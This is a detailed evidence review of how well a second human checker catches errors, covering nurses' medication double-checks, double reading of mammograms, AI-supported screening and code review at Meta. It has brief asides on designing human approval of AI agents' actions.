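In her article of May 2026, Westbrook writes that nurses in the trial were "10% less likely" to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. Two months earlier, the trial had reported an 11% improvement. Both figures can be right if the 10% is the fall in what each nurse caught, as in the first-checker comparison, and the 11% is the rise in what the whole procedure caught. Each nurse can do somewhat worse while the pair does better, as happened with the pairs in the simulated chemical plant.

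In the trial, only the early-career group caught errors at a lower rate with double-checks, and that difference could be chance. A reader could wrongly conclude that two nurses caught fewer errors than one overall from the article's description of loafing as an effect that often leads to "fewer errors being identified".

### Predicted and observed detection

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of the errors independently, together they would miss 33.7% of 33.7%, or 11.4%, and catch 88.6%. The same calculation for each group gives the predictions below:

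| Nurses | Detected with a single check | Predicted for two independent checks | Detected with an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Overall, the second check delivered about half of the improvement expected from multiplying the miss rates, 11 percentage points instead of 22. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Even if the true single-check rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 60.9%, two independent checks would catch 84.7%, which is above the top of the interval for double-checks, 81.9%. But for the experienced nurses, the shortfall was four points, well within the margin of error. Their results are consistent with both nurses checking as carefully as they did alone and missing errors independently.

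All this assumes that 77.7% is the share of errors that at least one of the two nurses caught. If it were the average of the two nurses' separate scores, comparing it with 88.6% would be meaningless. The loafing result makes an average unlikely. If first checkers' scores fell 10% from 66.3%, to about 60%, second checkers would have had to catch about 96% of errors for the two scores to average 77.7%, and no group in the trial came close to that.

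The drop in the first checkers' performance also allows a rough division of the shortfall. If second checkers slackened as much as first checkers did, each nurse caught about 60%, and two independent checks at that rate would catch 84%. Reduced effort would then explain the drop from 89% to 84%, about five of the eleven missing points, and dependence between the two checks would explain the other six.

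On these assumptions, the first checkers missed 40% of the errors, and the second checkers missed 55% of those. On the THERP scale described earlier, that is a weight of about 25% on complete dependence, between the moderate and high levels. Those levels are only judgements, so it is reassuring that a trial with real nurses gives a value within their range, although that value rests on several assumptions.

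Neither reduced effort nor dependence between the nurses' misses could easily explain the whole shortfall alone. If the misses were independent, each nurse's catch rate would have had to fall from the solo rate to 53% in a pair, a drop about twice as large as the 10% that Westbrook reports. If effort had not fallen, the dependence would have had to be almost exactly at THERP's high level.

Reduced effort explains the early-career nurses' results even less well. Two independent checkers who each caught 58% of errors would together catch 82%, well above the 73% that these nurses caught when working alone. The pairs caught only 67%, so something more must have gone wrong. Second checkers may have slackened much more than first checkers, or both nurses may have tended to miss the same errors.

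### Errors that are hard for every nurse

Some or all of this dependence could come from errors that are hard for both nurses to catch. By the variance formula given earlier, explaining all six extra percentage points this way would require miss rates that typically lie about 25 points above or below the average, for example 15% for half of the errors and 65% for the other half.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff had to find errors and avoid hazards when giving an opioid. 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy and 60% noticed a mismatch between the patient's wristband and the electronic record, while 95% drew up the correct volume. If the errors in the nurses' trial varied in difficulty about as much, that variation would account for two or three of the six points.

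Nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and the choice of syringe, while physicians were more likely to spot an allergy. A nurse and a physician might therefore be less likely than two nurses to miss the same errors.

The remaining points could come from second checkers making less effort than first checkers. Their catch rate on the errors that the first checker had caught would help separate the two causes. On the assumptions above, second checkers caught 45% of the errors that the first had missed. If they also caught about 45% of the errors that the first had caught, they were simply less thorough. If they caught 70% of those, the errors that got past the first checker were harder. An organisation can make the same comparison with seeded errors if it records every approver's verdict and doesn't stop at the first refusal.

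### From the simulation to the ward

The 2026 trial tested independent double-checking, a better procedure than most wards use. Nurses on wards rarely check independently, and Westbrook reports that those in the trial overwhelmingly thought doing so was unfeasible on a busy ward. In the opioid simulation, staff left to carry out the double-check themselves completed a median of one of its seven items. A hospital that simply requires two signatures would therefore probably see a smaller gain than the trial's increase from 66.3% to 77.7%.

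Approval software can hide each verdict until both people have answered, so the nurses' objection that independent checks are impractical doesn't apply to it. However, the loss of effort in first checkers is still a problem with approval software.

The planted errors were also unusually common, with more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses. On a ward where second checks rarely find an error, both nurses may slacken more than they did in two hours of simulation. A simulation also leaves out the harm that looking for a second nurse can cause, such as a longer wait for pain relief or an urgent antibiotic.

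Data from a working intensive care unit are less favourable to double-checking than the simulations. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues that covered 37,968 high-risk doses given to 4,417 children in the unit over 40 months. Compared with single checks, independent double-checks did not lower the rate of medication events, the length of stay or mortality. Double-checks took an average of 9.7 minutes and single checks 1.94. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and its records may omit errors that nobody noticed. Deaths and long stays also have so many other causes that even a useful check might not measurably change them.

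Macquarie University's *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids* announces a $5 million programme, led by Westbrook, to replace routine double-checks with strengthened single-checking in ten Australian hospitals. It calls the change safe and says research shows that double-checking "does not improve the detection of errors". That claim is too general. It may be true of the joint checks nurses usually make on wards, but independent double-checks improved detection in the 2026 trial, and experienced nurses gained a good deal from them.

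In England, Fylan and colleagues plan a 12-month study on six wards or clinical services in three NHS trusts to find out whether a randomised trial on wards would be practical. Single-checking will become the default, and the electronic system will no longer require a second signature for medicines that previously needed one only because of local policy. A nurse who is unsure about one element, such as a complex calculation, can discuss it briefly with a colleague instead of repeating the whole check together. Observers will record medication rounds before and after the change. The study has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the change causes errors to rise or fall.

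## What nurses do on hospital wards

Independent double-checks like those in the 2026 simulation trial are rare on hospital wards, even where policy requires them. Researchers have watched what nurses do instead and asked them why.

### Watching 5,140 doses in Sydney

In 2016, a team led by Westbrook watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, and published the results in 2021. Hospital policy required two nurses to check most drugs independently. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the preparation and several other details without hearing them from the first. The policy explained this at length, with a flow chart of each nurse's role.

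Seven trained observers followed the nurses and recorded the medication they gave, without seeing the patients' medication charts. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared these records with the charts. Unlike incident reports, this method finds errors that nobody on the ward noticed.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
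| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete double-check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The odds of an error are the chance that a dose has an error divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of an error are lower with a double-check than without one.

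Where policy required a double-check, two nurses took part in checking more than 93% of doses, but they followed the policy for only 1%. A manager who counted signatures would have thought compliance was excellent. The nurses knew they were being observed, so they may check independently even less often when they are not.

The required checks made no measurable difference to errors. The confidence interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the benefit that independent checks should bring. If half of the doses would contain an error without a second check, a double-check would reduce this to 39% at the most favourable end of the interval. A second nurse who independently caught 66% of errors, as single nurses did in the simulation trial, would reduce it to 17%.

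Priming is one possible reason for the poor result, and the kinds of error counted may be another. The researchers counted departures from the manufacturer's instructions and from hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. If both nurses considered a shortcut normal, a second check wouldn't correct it. Some errors, such as giving an injection too fast, happen after the check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether independence would have helped.

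The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time the first nurse took to find her. The researchers estimated that this took 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital and cost about A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook's 2026 article, citing the same study, gives about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year, apparently because it uses a figure of more than 3,000 doses a day instead of 1,800.

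### When nurses choose to ask

When a double-check was optional, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of doses, and these doses had fewer errors. The researchers suggest that nurses use their judgement about when they need help. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, perhaps because they were less sure of themselves. A colleague also has more reason to look closely when a nurse asks because she is unsure than when the same request comes 20 times a shift.

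Only seven of these 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the lower error rate. The difference came from errors in the dose, which occurred at a rate of 17.3 per 100 doses with a double-check and 29.0 without. Other errors were more common with a double-check, at about 12 per 100 doses compared with 8 without one.

Neither the result for required checks nor the one for optional checks comes from a randomised comparison, so confounding factors, which affect both whether nurses check and whether an error occurs, could distort both results. Optional checks will look less useful than they are if nurses ask for them with the hardest doses, and more useful than they are if careful nurses ask more often and also make fewer mistakes on their own. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, including experience and multitasking, but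 had no measure of how careful or unsure a nurse was.

The same problem affects the required checks. Nurses may skip the check on doses they consider easy, which would hide a real benefit. For example, the double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, no better than the 71 for doses that nurses didn't double-check. But if the double-checked doses would have had 90 errors per 100 without a second nurse, she prevented a fifth of them. Nurses may also skip the check when they are rushed and likely to make mistakes, which would instead make double-checking look better than it is.

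The study doesn't establish that optional checks work better than required ones. One odds ratio is statistically significant and the other isn't, but their confidence intervals overlap widely, and a rough test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.29.

### Why the check becomes a formality

Often no second nurse is available to double-check a drug. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip the procedure and how hospitals have tried to improve it. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% called interruptions a barrier, 83% blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65% said the lack of a second nurse made them less likely to double-check. Newly graduated nurses at an Australian hospital had a colleague check 97% of the relevant drugs during preparation, but only 80% at the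 bedside. Colleagues were already in the medication room during preparation, but a bedside check took one of them away from other work.

Asking for a double-check interrupts a colleague who may also be preparing a drug, and the interruption can cause an error. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 33% said they often felt distracted from their work when a colleague called them to a double-check.

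When time is short, nurses skip some parts of the check more than others. Observers at a British children's hospital, whose findings Zhao and colleagues summarise, divided the procedure into 15 steps. Pairs of nurses completed 11 of these at least 90% of the time, but independently calculated the dose only 30% of the time. They also often omitted the check on how fast to give an intravenous injection. A second, independent answer is most valuable for the calculation, which is also the part that takes the most effort.

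Repetition gives nurses another reason to check less thoroughly. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) describe 230 hours of observation on three children's wards in the north of England. One nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts saw no need to repeat the whole process, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is reasonable for the prescription, which hasn't changed, but not for the syringe, which someone must fill for each dose. An approver who sees the same supplier's invoice every month could similarly remember that the supplier is genuine and overlook a new account number.

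Nurses' checking also depends on which colleague they are working with. In one Australian focus-group study, nurses were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurse, much as laboratory participants worked harder when they expected little from a partner. Junior nurses in New Zealand were reluctant to challenge senior ones, and sometimes struggled to find a colleague they found approachable and trustworthy. Interviews with hospital staff in *Double checking medicines* revealed similar problems, including deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

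Two people checking together can do worse than one if one defers to the other. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recounts in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019) that some nurses in the Douglass simulation suspected an error but dropped their objection when a more experienced partner reassured them. A nurse working alone might have stopped the dose.

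### The signature as the goal

In all three hospitals that Sutherland and colleagues studied, most medicines officially needed an independent second check, but the observers saw very few independent checks. Two registered nurses had to sign, and the quickest way to get the second signature was a primed check, in which the first nurse tells the second what to expect. The researchers call these checks "performative at best". One nurse in charge of medication safety said managers had flatly refused to drop the requirement for oral medicines, although it was not a legal requirement.

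The list of drugs that needed two nurses also made little sense to the staff using it, which gave them little reason to do more than comply with the rule. For example, a nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler alone, but needed a colleague if she attached a spacer, a plastic chamber that makes the inhaler easier for a child to use.

Written policies often don't explain to nurses what an independent check involves. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) analysed the policies of 82 English hospital trusts, which run NHS hospitals. Every policy required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where the second person also guards against theft. Most required one for children's medicines (78%), complex calculations (78%) and intravenous drugs (77%). But only 63% specified that the check must be independent, and only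 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters.

Halligan and colleagues also asked medication safety officers at these trusts how often practice matched policy. Of the 48 who responded, 4% answered "always", 29% "most of the time" and 33% "some of the time". These are opinions rather than observations, and only 39% of the officers invited took part. The officers may have been too optimistic, given what observers saw in Sydney.

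The people signing sometimes disagree about what a signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes one trust where the people who wrote the policy intended the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. Both nurses could sign honestly without anyone checking the pump. The same could happen if a finance manager and an engineer each approved an agent's payment and assumed the other had confirmed the recipient.

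Hospital pharmacies can keep second checks independent without relying on willpower. A safety officer in the English survey said that pharmacy staff routinely make independent second checks and that the process comes naturally to them. *Double checking the administration of medicines* gives a likely reason. Many pharmacies put items that need checking in a separate area, so the second person starts later and without the first person's commentary. On a ward, the nurse who prepared the drug is usually present with the syringe during the second check.

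The Swiss survey helps explain why the practice survives. Although 28% of the nurses called the double-check a superficial routine and 45% acknowledged that two people sometimes make the same mistake, 94% were convinced of its benefits and only 7% thought they did too many checks. More experienced nurses were no more sceptical. Nearly all the nurses (95%) found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and about half felt that the check shared out responsibility. This reassurance may be valuable to staff in a stressful job, but it could also make the first nurse less careful.

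Fifteen percent of the Swiss nurses admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said that some of their colleagues did. The gap might mean that nurses underestimate how much they slacken, as people in the laboratory did, but it doesn't prove this, because one notoriously careless colleague is enough for a whole ward to say that some colleagues rely too much on the second person.

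### An intensive care unit that dropped the rule

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan spent five years trying to make nurses follow its double-checking rule properly. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) reports that at least four improvement projects failed to reduce errors appreciably. After another error in the children's intensive care unit in 2019, the hospital asked whether it needed the rule.

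To enforce the rule, the electronic record locked the screen whenever a nurse scanned one of the listed drugs and kept it locked until a second nurse signed. Finding a second nurse took between 2 and 32 minutes, and 7.5 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the patient waited and the first nurse couldn't use the computer. The second nurse would have been under pressure to sign quickly.

The unit then let nurses check most of these drugs alone and ask for help when they had a question. It kept the old procedure for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding, and left out heart patients, whom the hospital cared for elsewhere. In the first year, the error rate for the drugs nurses now checked alone fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. The fuller analysis, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, found no significant change in reported errors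 or deaths over 40 months, so the first-year fall is not good evidence that single-checking is safer.

A before-and-after comparison like this can reveal a large, sudden increase in harm, and there was none. But other things changed too, so it can't isolate the effect of the rule. Before the rule took effect, the hospital taught nurses about social loafing and the weak evidence for double-checking, which raised the share in favour of single-checking from 58% to 91%. The first year also overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have altered staffing and the mix of patients. And since the project followed a serious error, the rate might have fallen anyway, because unusually bad periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

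Removing the second nurse may also have changed how many errors were noticed and reported. She could notice a mistake and report it, or encourage her colleague to. A nurse working alone may never realise that she has given the wrong dose, so reported errors can stay level while real ones increase. A rise in reports may also reflect better detection. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, interprets its results as evidence that units detected errors better when they double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation.

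The number of reported errors was probably too small to rule out a moderate increase. Konwinski and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08% and a p-value of 0.49. With a p-value that high, an interval for the difference between the two periods would include zero, so this one presumably describes the error rate itself. That would mean about 20 reported errors in almost 38,000 doses. If there were ten in each period, even a 50% increase in the true rate could easily go undetected. These rates are far below those in the 2021 article, so errors must have been counted differently in the two publications.

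The result also depends on the unit's equipment. *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2024) points out that computers now calculate most doses and that barcode scanners often do the work of a second checker. In a unit with these tools, a second nurse has fewer errors left to find. It adds that the delays and locked screens could themselves have contributed to errors, in which case the hospital removed an unusually bad form of double-checking. A hospital without scanners, or with a quicker procedure, might get a different result.

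A cancer centre in Singapore had a similar experience when it stopped requiring double-checks, with six to eight reported errors a year before the change and four afterwards. These numbers also come from incident reports and are too small to conclude much from.

### What the reviews found

Alsulami and colleagues searched for studies published up to October 2010 and found 16, of which only three were purely quantitative: the trial in New South Wales, a study of error reports at a Glasgow children's hospital, and a simulation in Canada. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or refute double-checking.

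Of 195 errors reported in Glasgow, 130 occurred despite a double-check and 58 without one. These counts don't show whether double-checking reduced errors, because nurses may have double-checked most doses and the review doesn't give the share. If they double-checked 90% of doses, the error rate was about four times as high for doses with a single check. The rates would be equal only if they had double-checked 69%.

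In the Canadian simulation, ten nurses acted as second checkers of chemotherapy pumps, using either an old checklist or a new one that told them to verify the patient's identity. They caught 16 of 20 identity errors with the new list and three of 20 with the old one. The instruction made little difference to how many other errors they caught, which was 60 out of 110 with one list and 63 with the other.

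Eight years later, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and still found the evidence too weak for a firm conclusion. The share of doses that nurses double-checked as required ranged from 52% to 97% across the studies. Only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Where the other studies found no benefit, the reason could be that double-checking doesn't work or that nurses didn't do it properly.

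### The case for selective checks

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) accepts that the studies are poor but says this is no reason to abandon double-checking. ISMP points out that six of the 13 studies measured only whether nurses followed the rule, so they couldn't show whether it prevented errors. It says the other seven all found fewer errors with a double-check. Their agreement is some evidence even if most are too small to be convincing individually, but weak studies can share a bias.

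ISMP counts two good-quality studies in favour of double-checking, while the review counts one. They seem to disagree about the Douglass simulation, where the benefit of double-checking was clear for the wrong vial but not for the wrong dose. The other study followed 32 nurses in a Finnish hospital and found 56% lower odds of an error with a double-check. ISMP says this study described its checks as independent, but Westbrook's Sydney team says the study didn't define them. If the Sydney team is right, the study doesn't support independent checks in particular.

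Unlike the Sydney hospital, ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few high-risk tasks and drugs. It advises against requiring them for all children or for every drug on its own high-risk list. It says hospitals should first consider barcode scanning and computer systems that block dangerous orders. It also wants the second person to ask whether the drug and dose make sense for the patient, instead of only comparing the label with the order. The Sydney result is therefore strong evidence against routine primed checks but hardly any evidence against what ISMP proposes.

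Westbrook and her colleagues replied in the 2021 paper that the evidence doesn't support even ISMP's claim that selective checks are worth the effort. They also doubted that more training would make independent checks practical on busy wards. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), the later simulation trial, found a benefit for experienced nurses but concluded that the procedure might be unsuitable as a universal strategy. Westbrook now argues that hospitals should end mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one.

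ISMP and Westbrook now agree that nurses should make far fewer second checks, and differ mainly over who should decide when one is needed. ISMP would have the hospital select the most dangerous tasks in advance, while Westbrook would leave the decision to the nurse giving the drug. Her approach uses knowledge that a list can't include, such as the nurse's doubt about a calculation. Its weakness is that a nurse who is wrong but confident won't ask for a check.

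Patient Safety Solutions describes a case in which a doctor ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10, and the computer confirmed that the drug matched the order. The nurse began to worry only after injecting it, but treated the patient in time. An optional check by a second nurse wouldn't have helped, because the first nurse had no doubts before the injection. A required check might have, but only if the second nurse had questioned the order itself. For an AI agent's actions, an organisation could combine the two approaches by always requiring a second approver for a short list of actions and letting the first approver request one for anything else.

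### The British programme on single-checking

Researchers in England are trying to produce better evidence through a programme costing about £2.3 million. The Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs* is an observational study of how NHS hospitals double-check medicines, and of the costs and consequences. Next, the feasibility study described earlier will test how hospitals can move to single-checking on six wards or clinical services.

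According to the trial registry entry, ISRCTN (2026), the feasibility study had not started recruiting when its organisers registered it on 7 August 2026. They planned to begin in September and finish by April 2028. The main measure will be errors that observers find in doses that would have needed a double-check under the old policy, so the study won't rely on nurses to notice and report their own mistakes. The researchers will also record delays to urgent medicines and whether nurses leave other care undone.

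Fylan and colleagues' feasibility study excludes cancer wards, which have their own rules for checking drugs, so it won't cover some of the treatments for which a second check is easiest to justify. If it succeeds, a randomised trial is due to follow, but the trial's results are unlikely before the end of the decade.

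## Second readers of mammograms and reviewers of code

Two nurses who check a syringe together usually leave two signatures but no record of what each noticed. Breast screening programmes keep much better records. In many European countries, two specialists read every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each records whether to clear her or recall her for more tests. The programme later learns which recalled women had cancer. It also learns of interval cancers, which are found between a clear result and the next screening. Either the readers missed these cancers or they grew in the meantime.

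Clearing a woman is like approving an action, so clearing one who has cancer is a miss and recalling a healthy one is a false veto. Programmes differ in how they settle disagreements. Some recall a woman if either reader wants to, which amounts to a unanimity rule for clearing her. English centres use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides and can overrule the reader who wanted to recall her.

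### Extra cancers and extra recalls

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) uses a year of records from 33 English centres to estimate what the second reader adds. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied a Dutch region that recalled a woman if either reader asked for it. A smaller study from Barcelona, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, covers a programme that settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration.

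| | England | Netherlands | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenings | 805,206 | 99,013 | 28,636 |
| Cancers found with one reader | 6,428 | 616 | 137 |
| Cancers found with two | 7,055 | 698 | 148 |
| Increase | 10% | 13% | 8% |
| Women recalled with one reader | 4.8% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Women recalled with two | 4.1% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

The Barcelona study found 11 extra cancers, too few to make the difference in detection rate statistically significant, but the increase is close to the English figure. In England, arbitration removed so many false alarms that fewer women had to return than if the first reader had decided alone. The English counts leave out any cancer that the first reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

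Under the Dutch rule, the second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. That is between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer, far fewer than the 52 extra refusals per bad action in the report's opening example, which assumed independence. If Dutch second readers had been as prone to false alarms as first readers, and independent of them, they would have added about 2,260 false alarms instead of 530. The two readers evidently tend to suspect the same healthy tissue. So although dependence between approvers has drawbacks, it also reduces the number of extra false vetoes.

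Dutch readers also seem to have missed the same cancers. Of 866 cancers found at screening or within about two years, the first reader missed 250, and the second missed 168 of those, or 67%. Many of these cancers were probably not visible at the time, so the 67% overstates how strongly the two readers' misses were related. But if two equally good readers had missed cancers independently, only about seven of the 162 interval cancers could have been visible at screening, which seems implausibly few.

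A third check caught a few of the cancers that both radiologists missed. The Dutch mammographers, who take the images, noted whether they would recall each woman, and both radiologists could see the note. When a mammographer wanted a recall and both radiologists cleared the woman, a supervising radiologist looked again. The supervisor recalled 22 of these women, six of whom had cancer. The number is small, but it suggests that a third opinion can be useful when it comes from someone who looks only at disputed cases.

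The cancers that only the second reader finds are less dangerous on average. In England they were smaller (14.2 mm across versus 16.7 mm for invasive cancers) and were less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The percentage increase in cancers found may therefore overstate the benefit to health.

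The table may also overstate how much better two readers are than one. Its figures for a single reader come from radiologists who knew that a colleague would read the same images, and Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that they might read differently if no one else did. If first readers relax because of this, a lone reader would find more cancers than the table suggests. The English gain would disappear if having a colleague made first readers miss 9% of the cancers they would find alone, and the Dutch gain would disappear at 12%. Westbrook reported that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone, so a loss of that size is possible, but the screening records don't show whether it occurs.

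### When the second reader can see the first verdict

Some English centres hide the first reader's verdict from the second, which makes the second reading independent. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared these readings with ones where the verdict was visible, using records of 1.1 million women from 43 centres. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second did so 74.7% of the time when the verdict was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

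Second readers therefore seem to have copied some objections but not clearances. One likely reason is that first readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns almost nothing new from a clearance. An approver similarly learns little from seeing that a colleague has approved a routine request. If approval must be unanimous, copying a refusal can't let a bad action through.

Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second made no measurable difference to the share of cancers that English screening caught (82.4% when hidden, 82.6% when visible). Slightly fewer women were recalled when the verdict was hidden, perhaps because more disagreements reached the arbitrators. But first readers also recalled fewer women when their verdict was hidden. They had no earlier verdict to copy, so some of the difference probably comes from the centres, their staff or their patients.

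An earlier Dutch comparison, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found a much larger effect. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers when the first reader's verdict was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible, although the difference in the number found at screening was not significant on its own. Hiding the verdict also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. The Dutch programme recalled women whenever readers disagreed, so its result is more relevant to a unanimity rule than the English result is. Neither study randomly assigned readings to be hidden or visible, and their results conflict, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

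Copying also seems to depend on who read first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms read by 11 people in north-east Scotland. The second reader could choose to look at the first reader's opinion, and agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced. Four readers' agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on whether they read first or second, which is hard to explain unless some second readers looked. Pairs that agreed more didn't find significantly fewer cancers, but the study left out interval cancers, so it couldn't count most of the cancers that both readers missed.

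Second readers tend to find more cancers than first readers. Among English women whose second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict, second readers flagged 3,226 of the cancers that screening went on to detect, and first readers flagged 3,066. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports that second readers in London identified 69% of the 57 cancers on which readers disagreed. First readers may be relaxing because someone will read after them. Cooper and colleagues suggest instead that more senior staff often read second. The records can't distinguish the two explanations.

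### Reading order and fatigue

Fatigue could make two conscientious readers miss the same cancers. In England, both readers usually work through a batch of about 35 women's mammograms in the same order. If their attention fades, both will be least attentive at the end of the batch. If one of them read the batch in reverse order, at least one reader should be alert for every woman.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether two readers find more cancers when they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders. Their randomised trial covered 1.2 million women at 46 centres, and software assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and they disagreed about equally often in both groups. The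 confidence interval rules out a gain from opposite orders of more than about four cancers per 10,000 women, or roughly 5% of those found.

First readers' attention apparently did not fade during a batch, so the new order had no decline to correct. In an analysis added after the trial, they were as likely to find a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first. The share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% at the 40th, so they raised fewer false alarms.

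Batches of 35 might be too short to tire anyone. A follow-up by Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, looked at up to 200 readings without a break of 20 minutes or more and found no significant fall in the share of cancers caught. Average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. An observational study in Norway, which the follow-up discusses, found a 5% fall in cancers detected over the first 100 readings and a 19% fall in false alarms. Norwegian readers spent less time on each woman, which may be why speeding up reduced their cancer detection more.

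These results make fatigue within a session an unlikely cause of shared misses among English readers, who choose their own pace and breaks. They also show that faster reading is not always worse, so a manager who saw an approver's average time per request fall by a quarter couldn't tell from that alone whether the approver had become careless or more practised. The results don't rule out social loafing, because every woman in both groups of the trial had two readers.

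A careful checker can still find rare faults. Mammogram readers in England find cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, yet screening catches about 82% of the cancers that appear within three years.

### Replacing a second human reading with AI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every woman's mammograms need two human readers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading or screening supported by an AI system, which gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

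The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, which was enough to establish that the new method was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms, according to Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

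AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which implies that roughly one woman in eight still had two readers. The headline is misleading, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

The trial shows that a programme using this kind of AI support can drop the second human reading for most women. The second readers may still have been useful, because the AI also helped radiologists detect cancers and could have made up for the loss of a colleague. No group had a single reader without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about dropping the second reading without replacing it.

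### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Software companies also ask a second professional to check work before it goes ahead. A programmer submits a change, and at least one colleague reads it and accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. At Meta, the programmer can send the change to specific people or to a whole team. Sending it to a team invites diffusion of responsibility, because each member can leave the review to someone else.

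Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy in an experiment with 12,500 authors. When an author in one group asked only a team to review a change, software also assigned an individual, picked at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable. In the other group, the request went to the team alone. Naming an individual cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. One developer worried that these assignments would take attention away from other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before.

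The experiment measured delay, not missed defects. Diffusion of responsibility can leave a request unread for hours without making the review worse, and a named person who answers promptly may still miss a defect. The researchers did check that reviewers spent as long looking at each change as before, which is some evidence that they weren't rushing. But the students who followed the nearly perfect robot missed more defects than those working alone, even though they looked for just as long.

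Meta also required only one acceptance, rather than unanimity, before a change could proceed to further testing, so the author needed just one willing person out of many. An organisation that requires approval from three named people doesn't have the problem that assigning names solves, because each request already waits for all three.

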